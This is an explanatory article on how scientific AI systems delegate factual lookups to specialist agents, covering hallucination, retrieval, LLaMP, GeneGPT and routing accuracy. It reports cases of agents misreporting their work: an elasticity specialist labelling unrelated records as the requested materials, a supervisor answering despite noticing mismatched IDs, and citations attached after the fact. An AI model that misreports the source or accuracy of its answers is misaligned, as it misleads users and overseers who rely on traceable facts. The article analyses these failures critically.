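# Delegating factual questions to specialist retrieval agents in scientific AI systems

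## Language models, stored knowledge and retrieval

Some AI systems built for scientific work delegate factual questions to specialist programs instead of letting a language model answer them from memory. When a chemist asks for a melting point, or a geneticist asks where a gene lies, a supervising program passes the question to a specialist, which searches one database or one collection of papers and reports what it finds. The supervisor then writes its answer from that report. The designers hope delegation will reduce invented facts and make every statement traceable to a source.

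A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, its weights, until its predictions fit that text. The weights come to store a good deal of factual information. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights alone, without consulting a source. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the first systematic study of parametric knowledge suggested that it could supplement or even replace conventional knowledge bases. Systems that delegate factual questions instead look up the answers in external sources.

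### Why a fluent answer can be false

Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025), in *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, gave a small open model the words "The elastic modulus of steel is" and took the most probable token at each step. The model produced 200 GPa, a good value, then continued to the modulus of concrete because it had not produced the token that ends a text. The model produces a number because it is probable after the preceding words, without checking whether it is correct, and a wrong number can be just as probable. The same process can produce a melting point for helium at normal pressure, although helium stays liquid at that pressure however cold it gets. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

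Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why more training does not simply remove the problem. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model can learn spelling because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have no pattern, so a million other people's birthdays don't help it predict this one, and the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. The chromosome a gene sits on is similarly arbitrary. A melting point is less so because it depends on a compound's chemistry, but chemistry can rarely be used to predict it to within a few degrees.

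For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove a floor on the error rate of a model fresh from its first stage of training. With probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. If N is 100 million and sr is one fifth, err is at least about 18 percent minus δ. The share of facts seen only once matters because, when it is high, the training text probably missed many other facts entirely. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*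 (2023), finds no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once, such as references to published papers, so invented citations need some other explanation.

The floor applies only to that first stage. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But most of the tests that developers use to rank models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

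Rare facts may be stored in a model's weights even when the model fails to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it when given the passage that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, from both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent. Rarity reduced recall far more than encoding. For Gemini 3 Pro, encoding was 5 percentage points lower for facts from the least visited pages than for those from the most visited, while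 recall of encoded facts was 21 points lower.

A model may therefore store a rare fact in its weights but fail to produce it when asked. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Wikipedia is an easy case. A value that appears in only one database entry or one paper's supplementary file is probably much more likely to be missing from the weights altogether. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on nonexistent concepts and found that they behave much as they do with rare real ones.

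Exact facts are also risky because a slightly wrong value, such as 142 °C instead of 124 °C, can look just as plausible as the right one. Recent facts may be missing altogether, since a model's weights stop changing when training ends and cannot include a database correction made the following month. Gene positions can have all of these problems at once. *GeneGPT*, a system for genetics questions, had to answer questions such as which chromosome a given gene is on ("chr2", say), and precise coordinates along the chromosome can shift when geneticists release a new reference genome. Asking a model saves time for researchers with little training in genomics, as *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* describes, but these researchers are also the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

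### Retrieval, tool calls and agents

The obvious remedy is to give the model the relevant text before it answers. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and both the name and the original recipe come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A generator, which was a modest language model, then read the question together with a passage and wrote an answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of answer y to question x is

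p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

with the sum running over the few best passages z. Each passage counts according to how well it matches the question and how likely it makes the answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used the plainer arrangement that has since become common: run an ordinary search and join the result to the question.

Lewis and colleagues could update what their system stated by replacing its collection of passages, without retraining. But a model that retrieves passages can still draw on knowledge stored in its parameters. On one set of questions, the system answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer. Answers that don't come from the retrieved passages are a problem in a system whose statements are supposed to come from its sources, even though they would be useful in a quiz.

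Retrieved text also has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. For the word-prediction models of the 1980s and 1990s, the window was typically two words. For current models it can be the length of a book, but the instructions, the question, the retrieved passages and all earlier results share it. Storage and computation also cost money, so researchers keep looking for ways to avoid the lookup. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains previously retrieved information into an extra set of weights, so that the model can reuse it without searching again. However, a value stored in the weights no longer has a passage attached, which makes it harder for a laboratory to check the value against its record.

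Much scientific data is stored in databases, where finding a similar-looking passage is not enough. A model queries them through a tool call, a structured request to a program that returns a result to the model. The request must follow the database's schema, which lists the fields and values a query may use. The model usually learns the schema from its instructions. According to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), GeneGPT's prompt described the interfaces to a large public collection of genetic databases and included worked examples of their use.

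An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it plans, calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop a form that many scientific agents still follow, with three kinds of step called thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text that the model adds to its own input for later steps, with no effect on the outside world. An action is a tool call, and an observation is what the tool returns.

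For example, a user might ask which human chromosome QZT4, an invented gene, is on. The agent's first thought is that a gene database should hold the location. Its action is a query with the gene field set to QZT4 and the species field set to "human". The observation is an error message, because the schema accepts only scientific names. The agent's next thought is to use "Homo sapiens" instead, and it repeats the query with that change. This time the observation is record 20417, which lists chromosome 7. In its last thought, the agent recognizes that it has the answer, and it finishes with "chromosome 7".

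Yao and colleagues list injecting commonsense knowledge as one use of thoughts. This knowledge comes from the model's parameters, so a fact can enter the loop through a thought, without any lookup, and end up in the answer beside facts that came from observations. Yao and colleagues also labelled a sample of the loop's wrong answers by hand. They attributed 23 percent to searches that returned nothing useful and 47 percent to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck and repeating the same step.

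### Correctness, faithfulness and traceability

The word "grounded", often used to praise answers with sources, combines three separate properties. An answer is correct if it is true. It is faithful if it agrees with the source given for it, whether or not that source is right. It is traceable if a reader can follow it back to where it actually came from. The invented gene QZT4 shows how an answer can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the gene really is on chromosome 7.

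| Answer | Correct | Faithful | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chromosome 7", recalled from the weights, with no source | Yes | No | No |
| "Chromosome 11", recalled from the weights, with a link to an outdated web page that also gives 11 | No | Yes | No |
| "Chromosome 17", with a log showing that the agent miscopied it from record 20417, which gives 7 | No | No | Yes |

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test whether a statement is faithful to its source by putting "According to" and the source in front of it and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. They deliberately leave the quality of the source to a separate check. They also require the statement to be complete. "He was 25 years old" cannot be judged without knowing who he was and when. Scientific values have the same problem, since a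 gene coordinate means little without the name of the reference genome.

Traceability is harder to judge, because two answers can look identical and differ in where they came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the question of Germany's capital. A model may read "Berlin" in a document and cite it. It may equally produce "Berlin" from its weights, look for a document that agrees, and cite that. Both answers are true, and both citations support them. (The labels in this literature vary. Wallat and colleagues call agreement with the cited document "citation correctness", and keep "faithfulness" for cases in which the document also brought the statement about, which is closer to traceability.)

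Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a language model can attach a citation by matching words. In one example, their model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a passage from the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, left the Ledger passage in place, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. About 14 percent of citations moved in this way across two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 9 percent on a third set and 3 percent on passages from the wider web. These figures come from a small model and doctored passages, so they do not measure how often citations are wrong in ordinary use. Because a model can match words in this way, a citation it writes is weak evidence of where a statement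 came from. Better evidence has to come from outside the model's text, such as from a log of its tool calls.

### The case for delegation

A single agent holds all the tools itself, whereas a delegating system divides the work between a supervisor and specialists. The supervisor receives the user's question and assigns parts of it to the specialists, each of which has one source or one kind of tool and its own instructions and context window. They pass tasks and results to each other in handoffs, usually as text. The argument for this design has four premises.

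1. Looking a fact up produces fewer false statements than recalling it.
2. A specialist looks the fact up more reliably than a single agent holding every tool.
3. What the specialist finds reaches the final answer intact.
4. The system can trace each statement to its source and withhold any statement that it cannot trace.

Only the middle two are about delegation itself. A single agent with a database connection already gets any benefit of looking things up, and software can log its tool calls as easily as a specialist's. Delegation adds focus. A specialist has one schema to follow and a context window free of other databases' results, so it may well write better queries. But delegation also adds a handoff, where a supervisor can drop a unit, merge two records or fill a gap from its own parametric knowledge.

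The premises are also independent, so any one of them can hold while another fails. Lookup may far outperform recall even if a single capable agent can query every database as well as a specialist. A specialist may find the right record, but the supervisor may then garble its value in the summary. Tracing may work perfectly while the database is full of errors, so that false statements are correctly traced to their source. Each premise therefore needs its own evidence. For example, if a delegating system beats a model that has no database, the result supports lookup but does not show whether the specialist contributed anything.

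## How a supervisor delegates a factual question

*LLaMP* (Chiang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024), an early delegating system for materials science, takes its facts from the Materials Project, a public database of inorganic materials. The project calculates most of its values from quantum mechanics, so they are theoretical predictions and can differ from measurements. Other software retrieves the data through endpoints, which are separate server addresses that each provide one kind of record with its own schema. One endpoint returns formation energies, another returns stiffness, and others cover magnetism, electronic structure or recipes for making a material. LLaMP assigns one specialist agent to each endpoint, and a supervisor agent delegates questions to the specialists.

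### One specialist for each endpoint

The supervisor and the specialists all run the ReAct loop of thoughts, actions and observations. A specialist acts by making an ordinary tool call to its endpoint, whereas the supervisor acts by naming a specialist and giving it a question in plain English. The specialist then works through its own loop, sending as many queries as it needs, and writes a short report. The supervisor receives the report as an observation and decides what to do next.

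LLaMP has eight of these endpoint specialists, along with a retriever for crystal structures, an agent that runs simulations, and plain tools for running Python code and searching Wikipedia and the preprint server arXiv. The supervisor's instructions state that it has no direct control over the database, must give the specialists complete context, and should refine and criticize what they send back. The specialists need complete context because their only information about the user's question is what the supervisor writes in the request.

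Chiang and colleagues write the supervisor's set of possible actions as

Â = A ∪ L

where A contains the tool actions and L contains actions in language. They borrow the notation from ReAct, in which L contained only thoughts. In LLaMP, a sentence can also go to another agent and lead it to query a database. Chiang, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *LLaMP*, count this as an advantage, because people can read the requests and follow the reasoning. The disadvantage is that plain English has no schema. A database server rejects a query with an invalid field, but a specialist will accept almost any question and try to make sense of it.

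The 2024 paper gives three reasons for preferring this design to a single agent:

- **Modularity.** Each specialist concentrates on one kind of query while the supervisor handles the overall reasoning, and developers can add a specialist for a new endpoint without rebuilding the rest.
- **Less load on each agent.** An agent with less to deal with should be more accurate and efficient.
- **Less context spent on schemas.** A complex schema can fill a significant part of the context window, and a specialist needs to read only its own.

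Modularity mostly helps developers. They can also add tools to a single agent, although each one makes its instructions longer. The other two reasons are one claim about accuracy, and the 2025 version merges them. The evidence for it is thin. Chiang and colleagues report that a single agent "struggles" because it sees too much at once and often fails to follow the schema, but they give no score for it. They also argue that earlier single-agent systems for chemistry, such as Coscientist and ChemCrow, can't correct their own tool use. That argument is weaker, because self-correction comes from the loop. For example, the single agent that looked up the invented gene QZT4 read an error message and repaired its query without a supervisor.

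### A question about silicon and oxygen

Chiang and colleagues illustrate the design with a run on the question "What's the stiffest material with the lowest formation energy in Si-O system?" Formation energy is the change in energy when a compound forms from its elements, and a more negative value means the compound is more stable relative to those elements. The Si-O system includes all compounds of silicon and oxygen. The question is slightly ambiguous because the stiffest material may not have the lowest formation energy. The supervisor decides to find materials with low formation energy first and then compare their stiffness.

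The supervisor asks the thermodynamics specialist for the materials with the lowest formation energy. The specialist puts "Si-O" in the formula field, but "Si-O" is a chemical system, which has its own field, so the server returns an error about the formula. The specialist then reasons that the query "may be too broad or ambiguous". This diagnosis is wrong, but it leads the specialist to move "Si-O" to the chemical-system field, and the query succeeds. The specialist reports five candidates with their Materials Project IDs. One is Si2O5 (mp-862998), at −2.289 electronvolts per atom. The other four are forms of SiO2: mp-733790 (−3.039), mp-6922 (−3.037), mp-556985 (−2.993) and mp-556994 (−2.958).

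The specialist set the limit of five materials, which was not in the supervisor's request. The specialist also told the server to sort by formation energy, but Si2O5 comes first and has the highest energy of the five. The sort may therefore not have worked, and these may not be the five with the lowest energies. The supervisor accepted the list without comment.

Next the supervisor asks the elasticity specialist for the five candidates' bulk modulus (resistance to uniform compression) and Young's modulus (resistance to stretching). The request gives each candidate's formula and ID, but the specialist searches by formula alone. Quartz shares the formula SiO2 with many other crystal forms, so the server returns other forms of SiO2. The specialist still presents them as "the requested materials". Its report includes mp-11684 at 110.695 gigapascals (GPa) and mp-2374583 at 89.352 GPa, neither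 of which was a candidate. It also labels mp-1021503 as Si2O5, although the record it received gives SiO2.

The supervisor notices that the IDs in the report don't match the ones it asked about, but still picks the material with the highest bulk modulus in the report. It answers that the stiffest material with low formation energy is "likely" the SiO2 with ID mp-9258, at 310.27 GPa. However, mp-9258 was not among the five candidates, and neither specialist had reported its formation energy. The supervisor justifies its answer by saying that the material belongs to the Si-O system and has a high bulk modulus, neither of which is evidence of low formation energy.

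The supervisor could have fixed this with one more request, either telling the elasticity specialist to search by ID or asking the thermodynamics specialist about mp-9258. Its instructions even included criticizing the reports.

It's not clear that delegation caused the mistake, because the specialist had the IDs when it wrote the query, and a single agent might have left them out too. But delegation probably made the mistake harder to repair. A single agent could have looked back at its own query and seen that the IDs were missing, but the supervisor had only a report that described the wrong materials as the requested ones.

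The run also shows the limits of self-correction. The thermodynamics specialist recovered because the server rejected its query. The elasticity specialist's query was valid, so the server returned no error to prompt a correction.

The Materials Project now offers simpler access through a server, described in *MP + LLMs (MCP)*, that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The server provides two general tools, one to search for many materials with few details and one to fetch more detail about a single material. The search tool accepts either a formula or a chemical system, so the mistake that wasted one of the thermodynamics specialist's queries should no longer occur. Open Targets (2026), which runs a public database for finding drug targets, has released an official server of the same kind.

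Two short tool descriptions fit easily into a single agent's context window, so the argument from schemas is weaker for simple lookups. It still applies to questions like the one about silicon and oxygen. The fetch tool uses three endpoints, which don't include the elasticity endpoint. An agent that needs everything in the database must still handle many schemas.

### Designs that resemble delegation

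For the supervisor, delegation is much like any other tool call. In *EvoDS*, a system for data science, Yang, Ning and colleagues (2026) define the specialists as tools that the supervisor can call with a subtask as input. But a call to a specialist runs another language model, which interprets the request, chooses the queries and selects what to report, and can make mistakes at each step.

Several other designs also split up the work, and developers call many of them "multi-agent".

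| Design | How the parts differ | Who or what chooses the next step | What the answering model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with many tools | There is only one agent | The agent | Raw results |
| Fixed pipeline | By stage of the work | The programmer, in advance | Output of the previous stage |
| Choice among document collections | By subject of the documents | A rule or a model that picks a collection | Retrieved passages |
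| Team divided by role | By kind of reasoning, such as planning or criticism | A leading agent or a set order | Plans, drafts and critiques |
| Delegation | By source or kind of tool | The supervisor | Specialists' reports |

GeneGPT, Coscientist and ChemCrow are single agents in this sense. A fixed pipeline might always search the literature, then extract values, then write a summary, even for a question that needs only one database record. Its behavior is easy to predict, but it can't consult an unplanned source partway through.

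A system that chooses among document collections can pick the wrong one, just as a supervisor can pick the wrong specialist. But the retrieved passages go straight to the model that writes the answer, so no intermediate model can misreport them. The drawback is that the system has no specialist agent to try a different query when the first one finds nothing useful.

In a team divided by role, a critic may catch a bad argument or a missing step. But if the planner, writer and critic all work from parametric knowledge, adding more agents like them doesn't give the team a way to look up facts. They may agree on the same wrong melting point, especially if they use the same model.

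Real systems mix these designs. *Modular Large Language Model Agents for Multi-Task Computational Materials Science* (2025) describes MatSciAgent, which is similar to LLaMP in that a master agent identifies the type of task and delegates it to an agent with suitable tools. Its agents specialize by task, and these tasks include retrieving data, generating crystal structures, and running simulations.

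The system in *AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025), built at Argonne National Laboratory, combines delegation with division by role. A router receives each request first. It can answer a simple request itself, pass one that needs a limited lookup to a coordinator, or pass a complex one to a planner. The planner is one of the system's "drivers", which reason and plan but never call tools. The coordinator is a "helper", and only helpers can call tools or search documents.

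AISAC is a delegating system because developers can give each helper its own tools and document collections, and the software prevents the helper from searching any other collection. Some drivers criticize results, and others run tournaments between competing lines of reasoning. A planner can delegate to another planner, up to a fixed depth, so a report may cross several boundaries between agents on its way to the supervisor, whereas in LLaMP it crosses one. Bhattacharya and Som leave end-to-end evaluation to future work, so their paper is evidence of how the system works but not of how accurate its answers are.

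*MAASAI* (Riggi, Ingallinera and colleagues, 2026) describes an astronomy system of the same name that delegates tasks within a mostly fixed pipeline. An intake agent first checks that the request is in English and concerns astronomy. Another agent judges how complex the request is and whether it needs rewriting, and the user can approve or reject the result before the resource-intensive work begins. A planner then divides complex requests into steps and assigns each step to one of seven workers, while simple requests skip the planner. The workers carry out the steps in order, and later stages combine their results and check the answer.

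Five of the seven workers each handle one type of data: images, catalogs of sources, numerical tables, time series or raw measurements from radio telescopes. The other two handle literature and general requests. Because the work is divided by data type, a catalog worker may reach several archives, whereas LLaMP would have given each endpoint its own specialist. For literature searches, MAASAI keeps separate document collections for radio astronomy, solar physics and exoplanets, and hints about the subject of the request can determine which ones it searches.

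LLaMP's supervisor chooses which agent to ask next after reading each report, while MAASAI's planner sets the order beforehand. Planning ahead lets a user inspect the plan before work starts, but leaves less room to respond to a surprising result. MAASAI also has the advantage of passing structured outputs as well as text between steps. If LLaMP's supervisor had listed the material IDs in a structured field instead of writing them into a sentence, a program could more easily have compared the requested IDs with the returned ones.

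### Choosing the wrong specialist or the wrong tool

A single agent makes one choice among all its tools. In a delegating system, the supervisor chooses a specialist, which then chooses a tool. The supervisor may pick the wrong specialist, or the right specialist may pick the wrong tool. Yang and colleagues analyze when these two smaller choices should be less error-prone than the single large one.

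They assume that an agent gives every tool a score, equal to the tool's true usefulness for the task plus some random noise, and picks the tool with the highest score. For a single agent with K tools, the chance of an error is then at most

(K − 1) · exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

Here Δ is the gap in usefulness between the best tool and the runner-up, and σ is the size of the noise. A wrong tool can win only if the noise overcomes the gap, and the formula adds up the chances for all K − 1 wrong tools. For a supervisor with N specialists, where the right specialist holds k tools, the chance of an error is at most

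(N − 1) · exp(−Δ_M² / 4σ_M²) + (k − 1) · exp(−Δ_S² / 4σ_S²)

The first term covers the supervisor's choice (M stands for manager) and the second covers the specialist's. Suppose 12 tools are split evenly among three specialists, and the gaps and noise are the same everywhere. The single agent has 11 wrong options, while the supervisor has two and the specialist has three, for a total of five. The upper limit on the error therefore falls by more than half.

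This result is weaker than it sounds because it compares upper limits on errors, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee fewer errors. It also depends on the assumption that the supervisor can judge specialists about as accurately as a single agent judges tools. That seems doubtful to the extent that the supervisor sees only a short description of each specialist, because the right choice depends on the specialist's tools.

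The advantage also disappears when every specialist has exactly one tool. Then N equals K and k equals 1, so the second term is zero and the two limits are the same. LLaMP comes close to this case, with one specialist per endpoint. Its supervisor has about as many options as a single agent would, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to choose endpoints better. Any gain in accuracy would have to come later, when the specialist fills in the query with only one schema to read. The theorem doesn't cover that stage, where both bad queries in the silicon and oxygen run went wrong. The supervisor picked suitable specialists and they called suitable functions, but they filled in the fields incorrectly.

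This table illustrates the trade-off with success rates. A delegating system reaches the right tool only if the supervisor and the specialist both choose correctly, so its success rate is the supervisor's rate multiplied by the specialist's. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Single agent picks the right tool | Supervisor picks the right specialist | Specialist picks the right tool | Both choices right |
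|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases cover clearly different subjects | 85% | 96% | 95% | 91.2% |
| Two databases overlap | 85% | 88% | 95% | 83.6% |
| A stronger model, clearly different databases | 96% | 98% | 97% | 95.1% |

In the first situation, delegation cuts errors per 1,000 questions from 150 to 88. In the second, two databases hold similar records, so the supervisor often confuses them and errors rise to 164. With the specialist at 95 percent, the supervisor must choose correctly about 89.5 percent of the time to match the single agent. In the third, both the supervisor and the specialist have improved, but the single agent now makes so few mistakes that a second choice adds more errors than it removes. As a rule of thumb, delegation helps with tool selection when the supervisor's and specialist's error rates add up to less than the single agent's.

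Acharya, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science*, measured how often a supervisor chose the right specialist for a question. Their system for catalyst research has six specialists, including one that searches a government repository of scientific publications and one that simulates how catalyst particles grow. They used language models to help write 20 test questions for each specialist and recorded where the supervisor sent them. It chose correctly for 108 of the 120 questions (90 percent). All 20 literature questions reached the right specialist, but only 15 of the 20 simulation questions did.

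Single words caused some of the errors. The supervisor sent a request for "statistical analysis of particle sizes" from tracking results to the data analysis specialist, when it should have gone to the specialist for images and videos. The word "job" probably caused errors too, because three of the specialists submit computing jobs. Both are examples of the overlapping descriptions in the table's second row. Even if every specialist chose perfectly, the system would reach the intended tool on only 90 percent of these questions, so delegation would select tools better than a single agent only if the single agent chose wrongly on more than 10 percent of them.

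Real questions could be harder to route than the test questions, which language models wrote from the specialists' own instructions, probably echoing their wording. Acharya and colleagues expect real questions to be easier, because users can clarify or redirect a request. A little evidence supports both views. When four scientists tried tasks from their own work, the supervisor failed to send one task to the right specialist, but the task succeeded once the scientist selected that specialist by hand.

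The paper also reports that 97.5 percent of the test tasks were successful, but it counts any reply as a success if it arrived within ten minutes and was neither empty nor a refusal. Of the simulation questions, 19 counted as successful although only 15 had reached the right specialist, so at least four of the successes were replies to questions that had not reached the right specialist.

Choosing the wrong specialist does less damage if the system can detect the mistake. In the second row of the invented table, 120 of every 1,000 questions go to the wrong specialist. If that specialist reports in half of those cases that it has no such record, and the supervisor then tries the right one, 940 questions reach the right specialist and the success rate rises to 89.3 percent, compared with 85 percent for the single agent. But this requires the specialist to report that it found nothing suitable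 and the supervisor to act on that report. In LLaMP's run, the elasticity specialist presented other materials as the requested ones, and the supervisor detected the mismatch but answered anyway.

Yang and colleagues compared the full EvoDS system, which has a supervisor and specialists, with a single-agent version. Averaged over four sets of data-science tasks, the full system scored 0.424 and the single-agent version 0.389. The largest gain came from a set of only ten tasks, and the next largest came from a set of 102, where the full system solved about 12 tasks instead of 7. These scores are for whole tasks, so they don't show how often either version chose the wrong tool. Yang and colleagues also examined 50 failures of the full system on one set and attributed 18 percent to poor coordination between agents, which can't happen with a single agent.

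The supervisor may also answer without asking any specialist, a possibility that the two-stage analysis leaves out and that matters a great deal for factual questions. AISAC explicitly allows its router to answer simple requests itself. A request for a melting point looks simple, and a router that misclassifies it will answer from parametric knowledge.

Something similar may have happened in LLaMP. Chiang and colleagues note that the Materials Project's usual method of calculation puts bandgaps (a basic electronic property of semiconductors) 40 to 50 percent below their measured values. Yet one of their sample answers gives 1.12 electronvolts for silicon, the familiar measured value, and 1.42 for gallium arsenide. GPT-3.5, working without the database, gave 1.1 and 1.42. LLaMP's answer describes its figures as "typical for bulk materials" and names no records, so they probably came from the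 supervisor model's training. The values are good, and a reader who assumed they came from the database would have no reason to doubt it.

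## Looking facts up compared with recalling them

The first argument for delegation is that looking a fact up produces fewer false statements than recalling it. Early tests supported this by wide margins, although they partly measured something other than truth. Newer tests show that the gain depends heavily on the kind of fact and where the system looks.

### Two early results

In 2023, *GeneGPT* connected the language model Codex, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on computer code, to the query services of the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs large public genetics databases. Codex wrote each query as a web address followed by an arrow. At the arrow, a program stopped the model, sent the query and pasted the result into the text, and Codex continued from there. Finding a gene's official name usually took two queries, one to get the number of the gene's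 record and one to fetch the record.

The worked examples in the prompt mattered more than its descriptions of the query services. With only a description, the system failed every task. It got its best overall score with two worked examples and no descriptions.

GeneGPT's developers tested it on nine 50-question tasks from GeneTuring, a set of short genetics questions. Some questions concern SNPs, single positions in the genome where people's DNA differs. The new Bing was Microsoft's chatbot with web search.

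| Task | ChatGPT, from memory | New Bing, with web search | GeneGPT, with database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a gene's database name to its official symbol | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Give the official symbol for a gene's alias | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Name the gene associated with an SNP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Give an SNP's chromosome | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Give a gene's chromosome | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
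| List the genes related to a disease | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Decide whether a gene codes for a protein | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Locate a DNA sequence in the human genome | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Name the species a DNA sequence comes from | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The three columns come from three different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of lookup. GeneGPT also had a worked example for two of the tasks, but it was scored more strictly, by exact match, while human graders of the other systems could accept near misses. Neither the difference in models nor the worked examples could plausibly explain a rise from 0.00 to 1.00 on SNPs. Bing scored highest only on the disease question, probably because many web pages discuss what genes do.

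Chiang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with LLaMP, their delegating system for materials, because they also tested GPT-4, the model inside it, without tools. They drew 800 materials at random from the Materials Project and asked for each one's magnetic ordering, the pattern in which its atoms' magnetic moments line up. LLaMP classified 98 percent correctly and GPT-4 alone 48 percent. For the formation energies of common compounds, LLaMP's average error was 0.009 electronvolts and GPT-4's was 1.680. GPT-4 gave a usable answer only 18 percent of the time on that task, so its average error covers only those answers. An average error of 1.680 electronvolts makes the answers useless for discovering materials, which requires precision of a few thousandths of an electronvolt.

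### Consistent answers can be wrong

Chiang and colleagues also measured whether a system gives the same number each time, since an automated laboratory can't work with a value that changes from one request to the next. They ask a question N times, count the n valid answers, and take the standard deviation σ of those answers. The self-consistency score is

SCoR = exp(−σ/√n) × n/N

The first factor equals 1 when all the answers agree and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The second is the share of attempts that produced a valid answer. Suppose five requests for a bulk modulus give 170, 170, 171 and 171 gigapascals (GPa) and one refusal. Then σ is about 0.58 and n is 4, so the first factor is exp(−0.29), or 0.75. Multiplying by the second factor, 4/5, gives a score of 0.60.

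That score seems low for four answers within 1 GPa of each other because it depends on the units of σ. If the same answers were in megapascals, σ would be 577 and the score would be practically zero. The score is therefore useful for comparing two systems on one property, but not for comparing performance on bulk moduli with performance on bandgaps.

A system can be consistently wrong. On the bulk moduli of ten metals, GPT-4 alone scored 0.910 for consistency and LLaMP scored 0.900, but GPT-4's average error was about 41 GPa, compared with 15 GPa for LLaMP. Darwin, a language model with extra training on scientific text, did even worse on the bandgaps of materials with three or four elements, with a perfect 1.000 for consistency and an average error of nearly 2 electronvolts. A model that recalls the same false value every time gets a perfect consistency score, so asking again is a poor way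 to detect the error.

### A database helps only if the model can query it

Chiang and colleagues then replaced the database with web search and replaced GPT-4 with other models. The table gives average errors.

| Arrangement | Bulk modulus (GPa) | Formation energy (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 41.2 | 1.680 |
| GPT-4 with web search | 41.7 | 8.214 |
| LLaMP with GPT-4 | 14.6 | 0.009 |
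| LLaMP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.1 | 0.000 |
| LLaMP with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.3 | 0.531 |
| LLaMP with Llama 3 8B | 47.4 | 3.062 |
| Llama 3 8B alone | 41.9 | 4.501 |

Web search did not change the bulk-modulus error. It appears to have made the formation-energy error much larger, but GPT-4 with web search answered every question, including those that GPT-4 alone had declined, so the two averages cover different sets of answers. Access to outside text wasn't enough, and the gain came from access to the particular database that held the values.

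The choice of model mattered just as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the benefit, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small Llama 3 lost all of it on bulk moduli, and Llama did worse with the database than without it. This is the same order as the models' ranks on a public tool-calling leaderboard at the time (1st, 24th and 46th).

A model can look up one field correctly and fail on another. With database access through LLaMP, GPT-3.5 classified magnetic ordering with 96 percent accuracy, up from 23 percent alone. But when asked for magnetization per formula unit, it often requested total magnetization, a different field with a similar name, and didn't convert the result. Its average error barely changed, from 1.988 without the database to 1.896 with it.

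### When the database is also the answer key

LLaMP takes its values from the Materials Project, which Chiang and colleagues also used as the ground truth when they tested it. A system that copies the database perfectly therefore gets an error of zero, even if the database is wrong about the real material. The test measures how faithfully LLaMP looks values up, and it can't show that LLaMP's statements about materials are true.

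Scoring answers against the same database that LLaMP searches probably reversed part of the result for the bandgaps of common semiconductors. In the scored runs, LLaMP matched the database exactly, while GPT-4 alone had an average error of 0.978 electronvolts. But the database usually underestimates bandgaps by 40 to 50 percent, which would put gallium arsenide between 0.71 and 0.85 electronvolts instead of the measured 1.42. A model that recalled 1.42 would be right but would be scored as off by 0.57 to 0.71. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the models did "surprisingly well" on these bandgaps and that the deviation from the database was expected.

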